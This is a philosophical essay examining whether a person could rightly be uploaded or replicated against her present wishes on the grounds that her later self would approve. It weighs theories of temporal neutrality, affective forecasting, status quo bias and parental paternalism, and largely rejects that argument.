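# Should choices made now defer to what people would want after a technological singularity?

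## The dispute and the ideas it uses

Deference to later desires means making a choice now based on what the people it affects will want, or would want, afterwards, even if they want something different now. Parents and doctors sometimes reason this way. So do some people who look forward to a technological singularity, a hypothetical change after which technology far beyond today's could remake human lives and minds. They expect humans to live as software, copy themselves, or move into private simulated worlds. Critics object that most people don't want these things. Defenders answer that the choice shouldn't be based on today's wishes, because the same people will feel differently after the change.

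### A conversation and a reply

The 2026 blog post *Post-Singularity, Same Shit* gives a blunt version of the dispute. In it, Holly Elmore recounts talking to an unnamed engineer she describes as an "Anthropic person", after the AI company. Elmore had suggested that human contact might grow scarcer amid material abundance, since people would no longer need each other to get other things. "Most interactions will be simulated in the Singularity," the engineer told her. When she questioned him further, he explained that each person would have a private world, like the one in the film *The Matrix*, where simulated versions of their acquaintances would gladly do as they asked. Elmore asked what would happen if the real acquaintance wouldn't behave that way. She does not remember his exact words, but she recalls the gist as being that the real person has no rights over what the likeness does, and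 that the likeness would want whatever the user wanted.

This account comes from one party to a private conversation, and its most ethically important claim is paraphrased from memory. Elmore also opposes the companies that employ such engineers. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview about whether to publicly shame people who join these companies, Shapira introduces her as executive director of PauseAI US. The conversation is therefore weak evidence of what AI engineers in general believe, and no evidence of any company's policy. But the view is worth examining whoever holds it.

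Elmore objects that people do not now want to trade their friends and families for private worlds, and that the friends and families have not agreed to appear in those worlds as simulations. One reply to both objections is that we should judge what people want from the singularity by the outlook they will have after it, and find out whether the simulated friends consent by asking them. It is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with this reply. Parents make children do many things that the children dread but later appreciate, and it is far from obvious that ordinary people would dislike a world made to their taste once they had moved in.

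Suppose a 40-year-old woman understands what uploading involves and firmly refuses it, but would be content afterwards if someone uploaded her anyway. A defender of the reply counts her later contentment and disregards her refusal.

### The transition and what might follow it

"Singularity" has no settled meaning. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) writes of "living through the singularity" as something already under way, and starts from the changes AI has made to his own life and to Anthropic, which he co-founded. The dispute about later desires concerns a more drastic change, here called the "transition", after which technology far beyond ours could remake human lives and minds. On his blog Cold Takes, the writer Holden Karnofsky presents the copying of human minds as one route there, leading to a civilisation "deeply unfamiliar from today's vantage point". That unfamiliarity supports deferring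 to later desires, since people judge badly what they cannot picture. But the transition could also change the people doing the judging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* describes a world with no practical problems left. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that technicians in that world could rework a brain to give it a great critic's taste in literature, or a feeling of profound meaning on demand.

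An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer. No one has yet uploaded a human, and it may not be possible. According to Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* (2021), neuroscientists would have to observe and characterise the details that matter in a working brain, programmers would have to write software that simulates them, a computer would have to run it, and the simulated person would need a good enough virtual body and surroundings. Karnofsky guessed that the neuroscience was the hard part and that the hardware of 2021 might already be adequate. He saw no sign that neuroscientists were close, but thought uploading could come within a few decades if advanced AI sped up research.

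The woman's future contentment matters little if an upload can't feel anything. Karnofsky argues that it can. If one of a person's neurons were replaced with an electronic device that sent exactly the same signals, the person would behave as before. If the rest were then replaced one at a time, the person's behaviour would still not change, including what they said about their own experience. He reasons that if the experience had dimmed along the way, the person would have noticed and behaved differently. A sceptic can reject that last step, because if experience could fade without changing the signals, the person would keep reporting it anyway. The woman's case assumes that the upload is conscious and that it is her. In Karnofsky's own scenario, the biological person survives the scan and can exchange emails with the copy, whereas the woman would be transferred and her life would continue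 only in the computer.

A replica is a simulated person modelled, faithfully or with changes, on a particular human being, called the original. To illustrate a faithful replica, Karnofsky starts with the crude figure of the American footballer Jerry Rice in a 1990s video game, which runs and catches roughly as Rice did. He then imagines designers improving the figure until it jokes with its virtual children and files its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would. By then, he argues, it has a mind that works like Rice's. The simulated friends in Elmore's story are replicas with changes. They are enough like the originals for the user to enjoy their company, but more obliging.

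Existing technology can reproduce a person's likeness without reproducing the mind. In May 2025, an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage killing, addressed his killer at the sentencing. Pelkey's sister had written the words. According to The Yale Review's *When AI Speaks for the Dead*, the judge called the result "genuine". The video had no wishes of its own, so the only wishes anyone could consult were the sister's and, as far as she could guess them, Pelkey's. A full replica would have its own wishes, which is why the engineer could appeal to them.

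A simulated paradise is a fully immersive simulated world arranged to suit one occupant and populated by simulated people. Bostrom's utopia can take a related form, in which a benevolent superintelligence has uploaded everyone into a virtual universe and will grant nearly any request. But its residents still have each other, and much of what Bostrom suggests they do, such as competitive sport, depends on other people caring about it. In the engineer's version, each occupant has only simulated people for company. Occupants might not know they are in a simulation. Astral Codex Ten imagines a bored resident living as Napoleon for a century, from birth in Corsica, with little or no memory of an earlier life. Some philosophical accounts of thought imply that a person sealed in such a world for long enough would stop wanting anything.

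### Whose wishes

Suppose the woman's brother moves into a simulated paradise and misses her. She will not join him, so the operator makes a replica of her and alters it to enjoy whatever he proposes. The dispute is about the wishes of the person who will be changed, the original who is copied, and the replica. Nobody in it is likely to overlook the brother's wishes.

If the woman is uploaded, she is the person who will be changed. The example supposes that she is the same person when she refuses and when she is later content, and the defender takes her later attitude to represent her whole life. If she is copied, she is the original and carries on at 40 exactly as she was, with no new outlook from which to approve. The contented party is the replica, who did not exist when the operator made the decision and who seems to be somebody else. The defender's reply therefore appeals to the same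 person at a later time in the case of uploading but to a different person in the case of copying, so an argument that works for uploading may not work for copying.

Karnofsky's optimistic scenario gives both the original and the copy some protection. Only adults who want a copy have one made. The law treats copies as people with full rights, and they owe nothing to the people who created them. Copies must have full information about their situation. The owner of the server may not significantly change their surroundings without their consent, and must stop running any copy who asks to stop existing. The rule that copies owe their creators nothing supports part of what the engineer said, since an original who could command her replica would be something like its owner. But it doesn't follow that she has no say in whether anyone replicates her or in what they alter when they do. Karnofsky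 also describes the opposite regime, in which whoever owns a server may run anything on it. People could then experiment on copies, force them to work, or publish them for any other server owner to abuse.

### Four meanings of "would want"

Even for the woman alone, "what she would want" is ambiguous, and it is easy to slide from one meaning to another without noticing.

A claim about what someone would want can be a forecast of the desires she will actually have in, say, twenty years. Anyone who already knows whether she will become an upload can forecast an upload's desires if she will, or those of an ordinary woman of 60 if she won't. The person deciding whether to upload her doesn't know which forecast to make, because that depends on the decision. Claims about what people "will want after the singularity" are often forecasts of this kind, and they sound factual mainly because the speaker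 treats the transition as certain.

It can also mean the desires she would have if someone made a given choice. Her contentment as an upload is of this kind. If the example is right, that contentment is a fact about her, but it holds only if she is uploaded and leaves open what she would want if everyone left her alone.

A more demanding version considers which option she would prefer in retrospect after each choice. She might prefer uploading in both cases, so that if she were left alone, she would wish at 60 that she had uploaded. Her later desires would then agree whatever anyone did, and only her refusal at 40 would conflict with them. Or she might prefer whichever option was chosen. She would then approve of either choice, so her approval could not be used to decide between them. The example establishes only that she would be content after uploading, which fits both patterns. Contentment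 is also weaker than preference, because an upload can enjoy her days and still think that nobody should have uploaded her.

Finally, her idealised desires are what she would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly, starting from the values she has now. In principle, one can ask about these without changing her. Learning the facts might change her mind if she refuses because she expects life as an upload to resemble a bad video game, but it may not if she refuses because she wants to live among people whom nobody designed to please her. Removing that reason might take a change in her values. Elmore recalls friends saying that anyone clever enough would see how the singularity solves the problems people have with it, and compares this style of argument to the Borg of *Star Trek*. The friends' claim is about idealised desires, so showing that uploads are happy would not establish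 it.

Idealisation needs some values to start from, and one story in *Deep Utopia* describes a case with hardly any. A rich man leaves his fortune for the benefit of his space heater. The trustees cannot benefit a thing with no preferences, so they attach an AI to the heater, which slowly becomes superintelligent. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater, once it could object, had asked to be disconnected so that it could remain a heater. It would have very few values to idealise, so the trustees would have to weigh a bare refusal against the wishes of the far greater being it might become. The woman of 40 has long-standing attachments and convictions, and a defender who treats her like the heater ignores them.

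### Evidence and authority

People who agree on which later desires they mean can still disagree about why those desires should count. Some favor deference as evidence, taking the desires as a sign of what is good for someone and giving them less weight when there is reason to distrust them. Others favor deference as authority, which means that the desires settle the matter because of whose they are, whether or not they indicate anything else.

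As evidence, the woman's contentment is worth as much as its power to tell a good life from a bad one. The standard rule for updating probabilities makes this exact. Learning that she would be content multiplies the odds that uploading is good for her by

P(content, if the life is good) ÷ P(content, if the life is bad).

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 in 100 uploads would be content with a good life and 30 in 100 with a bad one. An upload's contentment then triples the odds that her life is good. But if the operator adjusts every upload until she is content, both figures rise to 100, their ratio falls to 1, and her contentment is no evidence of whether her life is good. Her refusal is also evidence, because she had known herself for 40 years, although she had never been an upload when she refused.

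Someone who defers on grounds of authority can ignore this arithmetic. On this view, her later wishes settle the matter because they are hers and she is the one who will live the life. But her present wishes are also hers, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why the decision belongs to the woman she will become. Consent, which the engineer's claim about replicas needs, is also a matter of authority. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even when there is good evidence that the operation will help. If the replica's willingness settles anything, it does so as a permission, which might cover how the brother treats the replica but not the decision to make her.

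The two kinds of deference can give very different answers. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia's rescuers do not operate, for people who feel that climbing Everest counts only if they could really die. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen when a climber dying in a crevasse changes their mind and begs for help, and whether the law should allow zones where no agreed word would bring rescue. The plea is close to worthless as evidence about whether the climb was a good idea, because almost anyone in a crevasse would make it, but it is very hard to refuse as a claim to decide about the climber's own life. A rescuer can hear that plea, whereas whoever decides about the woman of 40 can hear only her refusal, because the contented upload who would approve does not exist yet and never will if she is not uploaded.

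## The case for deferring to later desires

Someone who would upload the woman of 40 against her will can defend the decision with an argument in five steps:

1. A choice should answer to the people who live with its results.
2. After the transition, those people are mostly our later selves.
3. Our later selves will know what the new life is like, and we do not.
4. They will approve of it.
5. So their wishes should prevail over our present reluctance.

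The argument mixes two kinds of deference. Its first two premises give later desires authority over present choices, while the third treats them as evidence about what to choose. The third premise would equally support listening to anyone else who had uploaded. Both kinds of deference depend on the prediction that later selves will approve.

### The people who live with the results

An architect who designs a family's house only to please herself has made a mistake. Examples like this make it plausible that choices should take account of the people who will live with the results. But an architect can do that by serving the family's interests or by following their wishes, and the case for deferring to later desires requires following their wishes. People also have a stake in things they never experience. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, points out that philosophers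 who equate well-being with getting what one wants usually accept that people can be harmed when friends mock them behind their backs, even if they never find out. The woman of 40 may care in the same way about what becomes of her body and her friendships after she has left them behind.

A choice takes a moment, but its results can last for the rest of a person's life. In that sense her later selves outnumber her present one, even if a very long life as an upload gets no extra weight for its length. This argument rests on temporal neutrality, which Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, describes as equal concern for all parts of a person's life. Temporal neutrality explains why a sensible person goes to the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year. She may give the distant future less weight because it is uncertain, but not merely because it is distant. Brink justifies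 this by compensation, since someone who suffers now for her own later good will enjoy that good herself, whereas someone who suffers for another person's gain gets nothing back.

Thomas Nagel defended a similar view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that reasons are timeless. In *Nagel's Internalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper discusses Nagel's example of someone who will take a holiday in Italy. The traveller will have a reason to speak Italian there, so he has a reason to learn it now, whether or not he wants to. Nagel thought that a person who denies this fails to see the present as just one time among others.

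The main rival is what Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), calls the present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons depend on her aims at the time she acts. Parfit uses it to argue that prudence is unstable because it treats times and people differently. A prudent egoist cares equally about every time in his own life but sees no need to sacrifice for other people. If he may ask why he should give something up for someone else, a present-aim theorist may ask why he should give something up now for himself in 20 years. On this theory, if the woman does not care at 40 how an upload would feel, the upload's contentment gives her no reason to agree. Brink replies that the two cases differ because a person who sacrifices for his own future is compensated later. He adds that a momentary self does not last long enough to act or be repaid, so reasons must belong to persons, who do last.

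Brink seems to me to have the better of this exchange, but temporal neutrality does less for the defender than it first appears to.

It corrects what Parfit (1984) calls the bias towards the near, which he illustrates with David Hume's remark that people resolve a year ahead to choose the greater good and then waver as the moment approaches. The woman objects to the later life itself, so she is not being tempted away from a better future by a treat today.

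### When a person's values change

Nagel himself doubted that prudence covers such cases. He imagined a man who expects one day to replace his principles about what counts as a reason with ones he now finds pernicious, and who will then find his present principles pernicious. Nagel was not sure that the man's present beliefs gave him any grounds for judging what he would later have reason to do. If they did not, Nagel thought, the requirement of prudence might not apply.

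Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he does ask, she should regard him as merely his "corrupted later self". If his later desires took priority, she should break the promise as soon as he changed his mind.

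Brink holds that the young socialist and the older landowner are the same person, and that prudence demands equal concern for both. But he finds it odd that such stories treat the later ideals as fixed. Whether a radical young socialist becomes a complacent landowner probably depends on what he does in the meantime. If his present ideals are worthwhile, he can act to preserve them, and then no later self's ideals have to be sacrificed. Likewise, if everyone leaves the woman alone, no contented upload will exist to be disappointed. Equal concern for her whole life therefore does not favour uploading merely because an upload would approve.

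When a conflict between earlier and later ideals is unavoidable, Brink compares the worth of the ideals. The better ideals should win, whether they come earlier or later. If both sets are worthless, the person should find a third. If both are valuable, she should try to satisfy both reasonably well. If she can't, she can accept modest success at both or give each an equal chance, for example by tossing a coin. Since ideals never win simply because they are later, temporal neutrality does not imply that later wishes should prevail.

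Brink's defence also has limits that matter for uploading. He assumes that the nobleman plays a suitable part in changing his own ideals, and he makes an exception for someone who is unwittingly manipulated by others. An operator who adjusted the woman until she liked the result would be manipulating her. If the change were so great that she did not survive it, the upload would be a different person, and prudence would not require her to make sacrifices for that person.

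Choo offers the defender some further support. Gary, at 21, longs to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company in the hope of being posted there. He loses all interest by his late twenties, but the company sends him there for two years when he is 30. Choo thinks that living in Japan does not in itself benefit Gary, because he no longer wants it. Choo treats wishes about the past differently. Helen takes up singing seriously at 50 and wants it to be true that she sang well at university, though she didn't care at the time. Choo argues that if she did sing well, that is good for her at 50.

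Together, these verdicts favour later selves. Once the woman is a contented upload, her abandoned wish to stay as she was would be like Gary's wish to live in Japan, and her gladness at being uploaded would be like Helen's wish about her singing. But if nobody uploads her and she is glad of it at 60, that gladness benefits her in the same way. Choo's view is also about when a person benefits, so it leaves open who may decide. When the operator uploads the woman, he frustrates a wish she still has.

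### Whether future reasons count now

Even if the upload's wishes will give her reasons once she exists, they may not give the woman reasons at 40. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, examines this question, assuming that all reasons come from desires. His example is a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff and does not care at all that a fall might leave him in pain for life. Most philosophers who share Shemmer's assumption think that the mountaineer has a reason to be careful only if he now wants something that a fall would spoil.

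David Sobel disagrees. He holds that reasons transfer backwards in time, so anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. This is close to what a defender of deferring to later desires needs. Sobel justifies the principle on the grounds that a person who follows it serves her own concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes future concerns already count, which is the point in dispute. A birthday ten years away is one's own, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines someone who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. It is hard to believe that he must start working now for the success of a pursuit that does not attract him.

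Shemmer concludes that future reasons sometimes have authority now, but never fundamentally. They have it because people misjudge what they care about, especially under temptation or social pressure. In one example, Ilya, who is 20, is planning a road trip and knows that his friends may talk him into speeding. He decides in advance to treat his future reasons, such as avoiding the agony of an accident, as very important, and to give less weight to any contrary desires on the road. Shemmer compares this to a constitution, which a simple majority cannot overturn. The policy makes sense to the extent that Ilya tends to misjudge how much the future matters to him.

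If the woman refused out of a passing fear, she might have similar reason to discount her refusal. But Ilya's policy works by keeping him faithful to what he already cares about. If the refusal expresses what the woman cares about most, Shemmer's account gives her no reason to defer to an upload who cares about other things. She could even adopt her own policy to keep enthusiastic friends from talking her out of it.

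Philosophers who think, as Parfit did, that reasons come from facts rather than desires typically accept that a reason someone will have later is also a reason for them now. But they think the woman's reason comes from how good the upload's life would be, and that the upload's approval matters only as a sign of that.

### What later selves would know

The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known account of why people may be unable to judge a new life in advance. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022), Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and also changes her core preferences. Her standard example is becoming a parent, and uploading one's mind to a computer would surely qualify too. People usually make big decisions by imagining how each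 option would feel. Paul argues that this fails for transformative experiences, because people cannot imagine the experience and do not know how their changed selves would value it.

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. They typically compare how happy one group expects to be after an event with how happy another group reports being once it has happened. The two studies in *Be optimistic or be cautious?* instead compared people's predictions about the outcome of allocation decisions with the same people's later feelings. In the first study, the 42 participants predicted an average emotional reaction of 7.05 to a good outcome and later reported 6.35. For a bad outcome, they predicted 6.29 and reported 5.78. The second study, with 96 participants, found similar gaps of 6.94 against 6.34 for the good outcome and 6.01 against 5.52 for the bad one. A small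 virtual reality experiment, *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, similarly found that participants expected events to be more arousing, and more pleasant or unpleasant, than they turned out to be.

*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* gives the usual name for this pattern, the impact bias, meaning that people expect their feelings to be stronger and last longer than they do. A later paper, *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, cautions that people don't always overestimate, since some studies find underestimates and others find accurate forecasts. Mathony and Messerli also note Levine and colleagues' criticism that the procedure itself produces some of the apparent error. If forecasters answer with the event in mind while people reporting their actual feelings describe how they feel in general, a gap can appear even when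 the forecasts were right.

Mathony and Messerli tested Paul's claim by comparing studies of transformative events, such as serious illness, with studies of ordinary ones, such as football matches. In their meta-analysis, people predicted their happiness no less accurately for the transformative events. This counts against the idea that life-changing experiences are especially hard to foresee. However, happiness is only a rough measure of what Paul means by the value of an experience, and none of the events was as strange as becoming software.

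These findings give the defender modest support. The woman may well overestimate how bad life as an upload would feel, but for the same reason an enthusiast may overestimate how good it would feel. The participants in the allocation studies were right that a good outcome would make them happy, and wrong only about how happy. More importantly, the studies show that people misjudge how an outcome will feel, not that later desires have authority. The research is relevant if the woman refuses because she expects to be miserable, but not if she refuses because she wants friends whom nobody designed.

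Suppose a man loses the use of his legs and two years later rates his life as highly as he did before. He may have discovered that this life is better than he feared, or he may have lowered his standards, and we can't tell which from his rating alone. But even if he is right that his life is good, his contentment would not have given anyone the right to injure him.

### Attachment to the way things are

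Perhaps the woman refuses only because she is used to the way she is. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It cites a study in which two groups of Californian electricity customers chose between combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

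Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, she must explain why the present amount happens to be best, since most possible amounts are not. Their example is intelligence. Many people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it, and Bostrom and Ord suspect them of bias unless they can give a reason.

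Bostrom and Ord do not discuss uploading, and applying their test to it requires a quantity that can go up or down, such as length of life. If the woman rejects a life of 500 years, the defender can ask whether she would rather die at 50, and if not, why the normal span should be ideal. That is a fair challenge if she objects to living longer, but she may object instead to the share of her company that would be simulated. That share is already almost zero, so she can pass the test by answering that a smaller one would be no worse. Bostrom and Ord also observe that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because it is less surprising for a wide range of values to include an optimum.

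A second version of the test begins with a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain. People use a permanent gene therapy to offset the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave them cleverer than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord argue that it would have been good to use the therapy even without the poison. In the uploading version, the woman has a fatal disease and accepts an upload as the only way to survive, and doctors later become able to give her a healthy body. Her refusal while healthy starts to look like mere attachment to the status quo if she thinks now that she would remain an upload, but not if she thinks she should go back. She has to answer at 40, because asking the upload would bring back the problem of changed preferences.

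There are also good reasons to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of a change can outweigh its benefits, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. They also accept that risk can justify caution, but they insist on counting unexpected gains as well as losses. The woman could lose everyone who stays behind, and if the procedure is irreversible, she could not correct a mistake. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof.

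Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a bias towards the status quo can be fully rational. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. In the Book of Job, for example, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, but Job still has reason to wish that he had kept the first ones. A person can likewise prefer her actual friends to wittier and kinder simulated ones without error. Nebel says this only partly rescues defenders of the status quo, because strong enough benefits could outweigh the reason to preserve what exists. He also doubts that better information would remove the preference in many cases.

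Bostrom and Ord limit their test to whether a change would have good consequences, and leave open that moral constraints might forbid it anyway. The test could therefore show at most that the woman misjudges her prospects, not that an operator may overrule her.

Status quo bias could also distort the upload's judgement. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90% kept what they had received. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. Either way, once the woman is an upload, being an upload is her status quo, and she might prefer it for the same reason she now prefers having a body. A defender who discounts her refusal as attachment to the familiar should discount her later approval too.

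### Approval as a forecast

The claim that people's later selves will approve is a prediction. A defender can say it is far from obvious that people would dislike such a life, but that is not evidence that they would like it. Surveys about the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device for giving people any experience they choose, are little help because respondents have never been inside one.

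The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the claim that we do not know what the new life is like. If the woman cannot judge how she would feel as an upload, it is unclear how the defender can. He might answer that he is predicting her attitude from how people generally adjust to change, without imagining her experience. This is reasonable, but the more the new life differs from anything people have adjusted to before, the less he can infer from their record. Or he might be confident because technicians could alter uploads until they approved, but approval produced this way, as with the operator who adjusts every upload, is no evidence that the life is good. Elizabeth Harman has argued, using cases without such tampering, that even correctly expecting to be glad does not always justify a choice.

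If a thousand volunteers uploaded and most said years later that they were glad, the defender would have more than a guess. But the volunteers would have wanted to upload, so their satisfaction would be a poor guide to how the woman would feel, because she had refused.

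## The comparison with raising a child

Parents regularly make decisions for a child because they expect her to approve later. They send a four-year-old to her first day of school even though she dreads it, because they expect her to be glad of it when she is older. Much of raising a child consists of such decisions, so a defender of deference who would upload the woman of 40 can say that his proposal is not very strange.

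The comparison rests on more than the fact that children usually change their minds. A child cannot picture what it is like to read a novel or fall in love, so her wish to stay at home with her toys counts for little against those experiences. The adult she becomes has known both lives and can compare them. She is also the same person as the child, so nobody has sacrificed the child for a stranger. Growing up changes what people care about as well as what they know, yet few adults wish their parents had given them the life they wanted at five. If uploads remember having bodies and understand far more than we do, they may be to us as adults are to children. The woman's refusal would then deserve the sympathy a kind parent gives a frightened child, but it would not decide what happens to her.

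Whether that follows depends on what entitles parents to overrule children in the first place.

### Gratitude as a limit on parents

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as, roughly, interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. He argues that parents may do this because children lack some of the capacities that fully rational decisions require, and because they face real and permanent dangers. A young child, for example, finds it very hard to put off a pleasure. Dworkin places a moral limit on this power by tying it to the child's later approval. He compares parental restrictions to a "wager" that the child will eventually see the sense of them, and speaks of "future-oriented consent", which looks to what the child will come to welcome.

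In this account, parents have power over a child because the child is in danger and cannot yet make the decision, and the prospect of the child's later approval limits how they may use that power. A parent who expects no thanks for a restriction, even decades later, has a reason to drop it. But expecting thanks does not give anyone that power, so a neighbour who correctly predicts that a boy will one day be grateful for piano lessons still may not force him to take them.

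A grown child may also disapprove of a decision her parents weren't wrong to make. Suppose a couple has their daughter vaccinated against measles, and she later joins a religious group that rejects vaccines. She resents the decision, though her parents had good reason to expect her approval. The limit on parents' choices must therefore depend on what they can reasonably expect their child to approve of, not only on whether she eventually does.

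### Three upbringings

Parents might have their daughter vaccinated at four, while she screams. They might send her to school for 12 years, though at first she begs to stay at home. Or they might want her to take over the family hotel, and design her whole upbringing so that as an adult she will be unable to want any other life. At 30 she may be grateful for any of these, and she may be most grateful for the hotel upbringing, since her parents planned for her to be. Her gratitude therefore can't explain why vaccination and schooling are usually acceptable and the hotel upbringing is not.

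Vaccination protects a child's health, which Dworkin counts among the goods people want whatever else they want. It also does not change the standards by which she will later judge it. If her parents had given in to her screaming and she had caught measles, she would probably wish at 30 that they had insisted, so her approval of vaccination would not depend on which choice they had made.

Schooling is a harder case because it shapes the values people later use to judge it. Twelve years of books and exams tend to produce people who value books and exams, and a girl who spent those years herding goats might have been glad of that instead. Dworkin notes that people defend compulsory education as they defend health, as useful for almost any plan of life. That defense is convincing for reading and arithmetic, but less so for the twelfth year. It matters more that school normally leaves a pupil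 able to reject it. She learns to read, so she can read attacks on schooling, and plenty of people leave school resenting it. A former pupil's gratitude is therefore some evidence that her school was good. Gratitude for the hotel upbringing, like the contentment of an adjusted upload, is no such evidence, because the parents designed the upbringing to produce it.

B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a whole community of this kind. As Abdullayeva explains in *Educating for Autonomy* (2020), its members can choose anything they like, but conditioning since childhood has taught them to want only what they can have. She argues that autonomy requires both the competence to reason well and authentic desires to reason from. The hotel's heir might be excellent at reasoning about suppliers and prices, and lack only authentic desires.

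But every upbringing instils desires before a child can assess them. Abdullayeva quotes the philosopher of education Richard Peters, who wrote that children must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". If desires that came from parents were never a person's own, nobody would have desires of their own. The complaint against the hotel upbringing must therefore be that the parents set out to remove their daughter's ability to revise the desires they gave her.

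### Who judges an upbringing

Joel Feinberg's 1980 idea of a child's "right to an open future" seems to fit this complaint well. As Millum (2014) explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg thought that children have versions of adult rights, such as the right to choose one's religion, which adults must hold in trust for them. A child cannot use such a right yet, but others can violate it in advance by closing off her options. Someone who cut off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk down the street, although she cannot walk yet. Feinberg wanted education to send children into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible".

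Suppose, though, that the hotel's heir has savings, a good general education and parents who would let her leave. She has all the usual options, and only her own preferences keep her where she is. According to Millum, Feinberg found the effect of upbringing on character "problematic almost to the point of paradox". Parents are supposed to save certain choices for the future adult, but they also help to form the adult who will make them, so they cannot treat her wishes as a fixed guide. Feinberg answered that heredity and early surroundings give a child a bent before any question of education arises, and that parents should then respect it. Millum objects that good parents often work against a child's bent, as when they make a lazy child exercise or help a shy one practise talking to people. Parents who left a child to work out her own moral character would deserve criticism.

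Millum also doubts that parents can use the right to work out what they owe a child. If it requires as many options as possible, a mother violates it by taking a job in a city where her son's new school has no music lessons. If it requires only a reasonable range, someone must first decide which options matter. *No right to an open future* similarly argues that whatever is sound in claims about such a right can be justified by the child's interests or by other, uncontroversial rights. Millum explains extreme cases like the hotel upbringing more simply. Shaping someone's preferences is not wrong in itself, but parents who brainwash a child until she cannot think for herself wrong her by damaging her capacity for autonomous action.

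Matthew Clayton makes the later adult's judgment more central. *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013) starts from an ideal of independence, on which people should be able to endorse the rules that govern their lives. Clayton compares parents to the state because people choose neither their parents nor the state they are born into. As Franklin-Hall (2019) notes in *What Parents May Teach their Children*, the comparison also relies on the fact that both use coercion and have a lasting effect on people's prospects. A small child has no considered convictions for her parents to offend, but as an adult she can look back and reject what they did.

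Clayton calls such rejection "morally troubling". He adds that parents cannot predict which religion or ideals their child will adopt as a free adult, and that they can bring her up adequately without enrolling her in any. He concludes that they have a strong reason not to raise her as a member of a religion, and that for the same reason they should not raise her as a committed atheist.

This helps the defender less than it seems to. It does make today's choices depend on a later self's judgment, but Clayton is concerned with whether the grown child *might* reject her upbringing. If parents only had to prevent her from actually rejecting it, the hotel upbringing would be the safest choice. His argument assumes an education that leaves her able to judge her upbringing for herself, which is why her parents cannot predict her judgment. By the same reasoning, an absence of complaints from uploads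 would be reassuring only if they were able to complain.

Clayton's critics think he asks too much of parents. Franklin-Hall replies that parents can't avoid some responsibility for whatever outlook a child starts with, so they may reasonably raise her by their own view of what is true and valuable. *Perfectionism for children, anti-perfectionism for adults* argues that the leading reasons for the kind of neutrality Clayton wants apply to adults but not to children. If these critics are right, parents may do more to steer a child towards a good life than anyone may do to steer an adult. The defender can't claim the same freedom until he shows that the woman of 40 is in a child's position.

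### How far the woman resembles a child

Parents may force a child to go to school and take a bath, but nobody may force an injured adult to accept life-saving treatment or an illiterate adult to learn to read. Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), asks why. Many adults choose badly and we let them, so the usual answer, that children choose badly, doesn't explain the difference. Schapiro argues that young children cannot yet make choices that are fully their own, whether good or bad. They act on impulses and have not yet formed a settled point of view from which to accept or reject them, so a child is, in her phrase, "not yet herself". A father who insists on warm pyjamas for his two-year-old does not override a settled will, because she doesn't have one. If he forced warm pyjamas on his wife, she could rightly object that he was treating her like a child.

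Schapiro applies similar reasoning to severe depression. If a friend tries to quit a job she normally enjoys during a depressive episode, she may not be speaking for herself, and stopping her may not overrule her. The woman of 40 is neither a child nor depressed, and her refusal is informed and long-standing. If she had refused in a panic, others might reasonably ask her again once she was calm, but her panic would not justify uploading her in the meantime.

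Incapacity alone would not be enough anyway. Schapiro points out that a child who cannot govern herself is under outside control whether her impulses or adults rule her. Adults have to make their rule better than rule by impulse, by protecting the child's interests and helping her learn to govern herself. Kind rule that keeps her childish fails this test. It is unclear who would have such duties to the woman. The operator might be working for a brother who misses her, or for a company that charges by the upload. A court could appoint a guardian with strict duties, but courts do that for adults who have lost the capacity to decide, and she has not.

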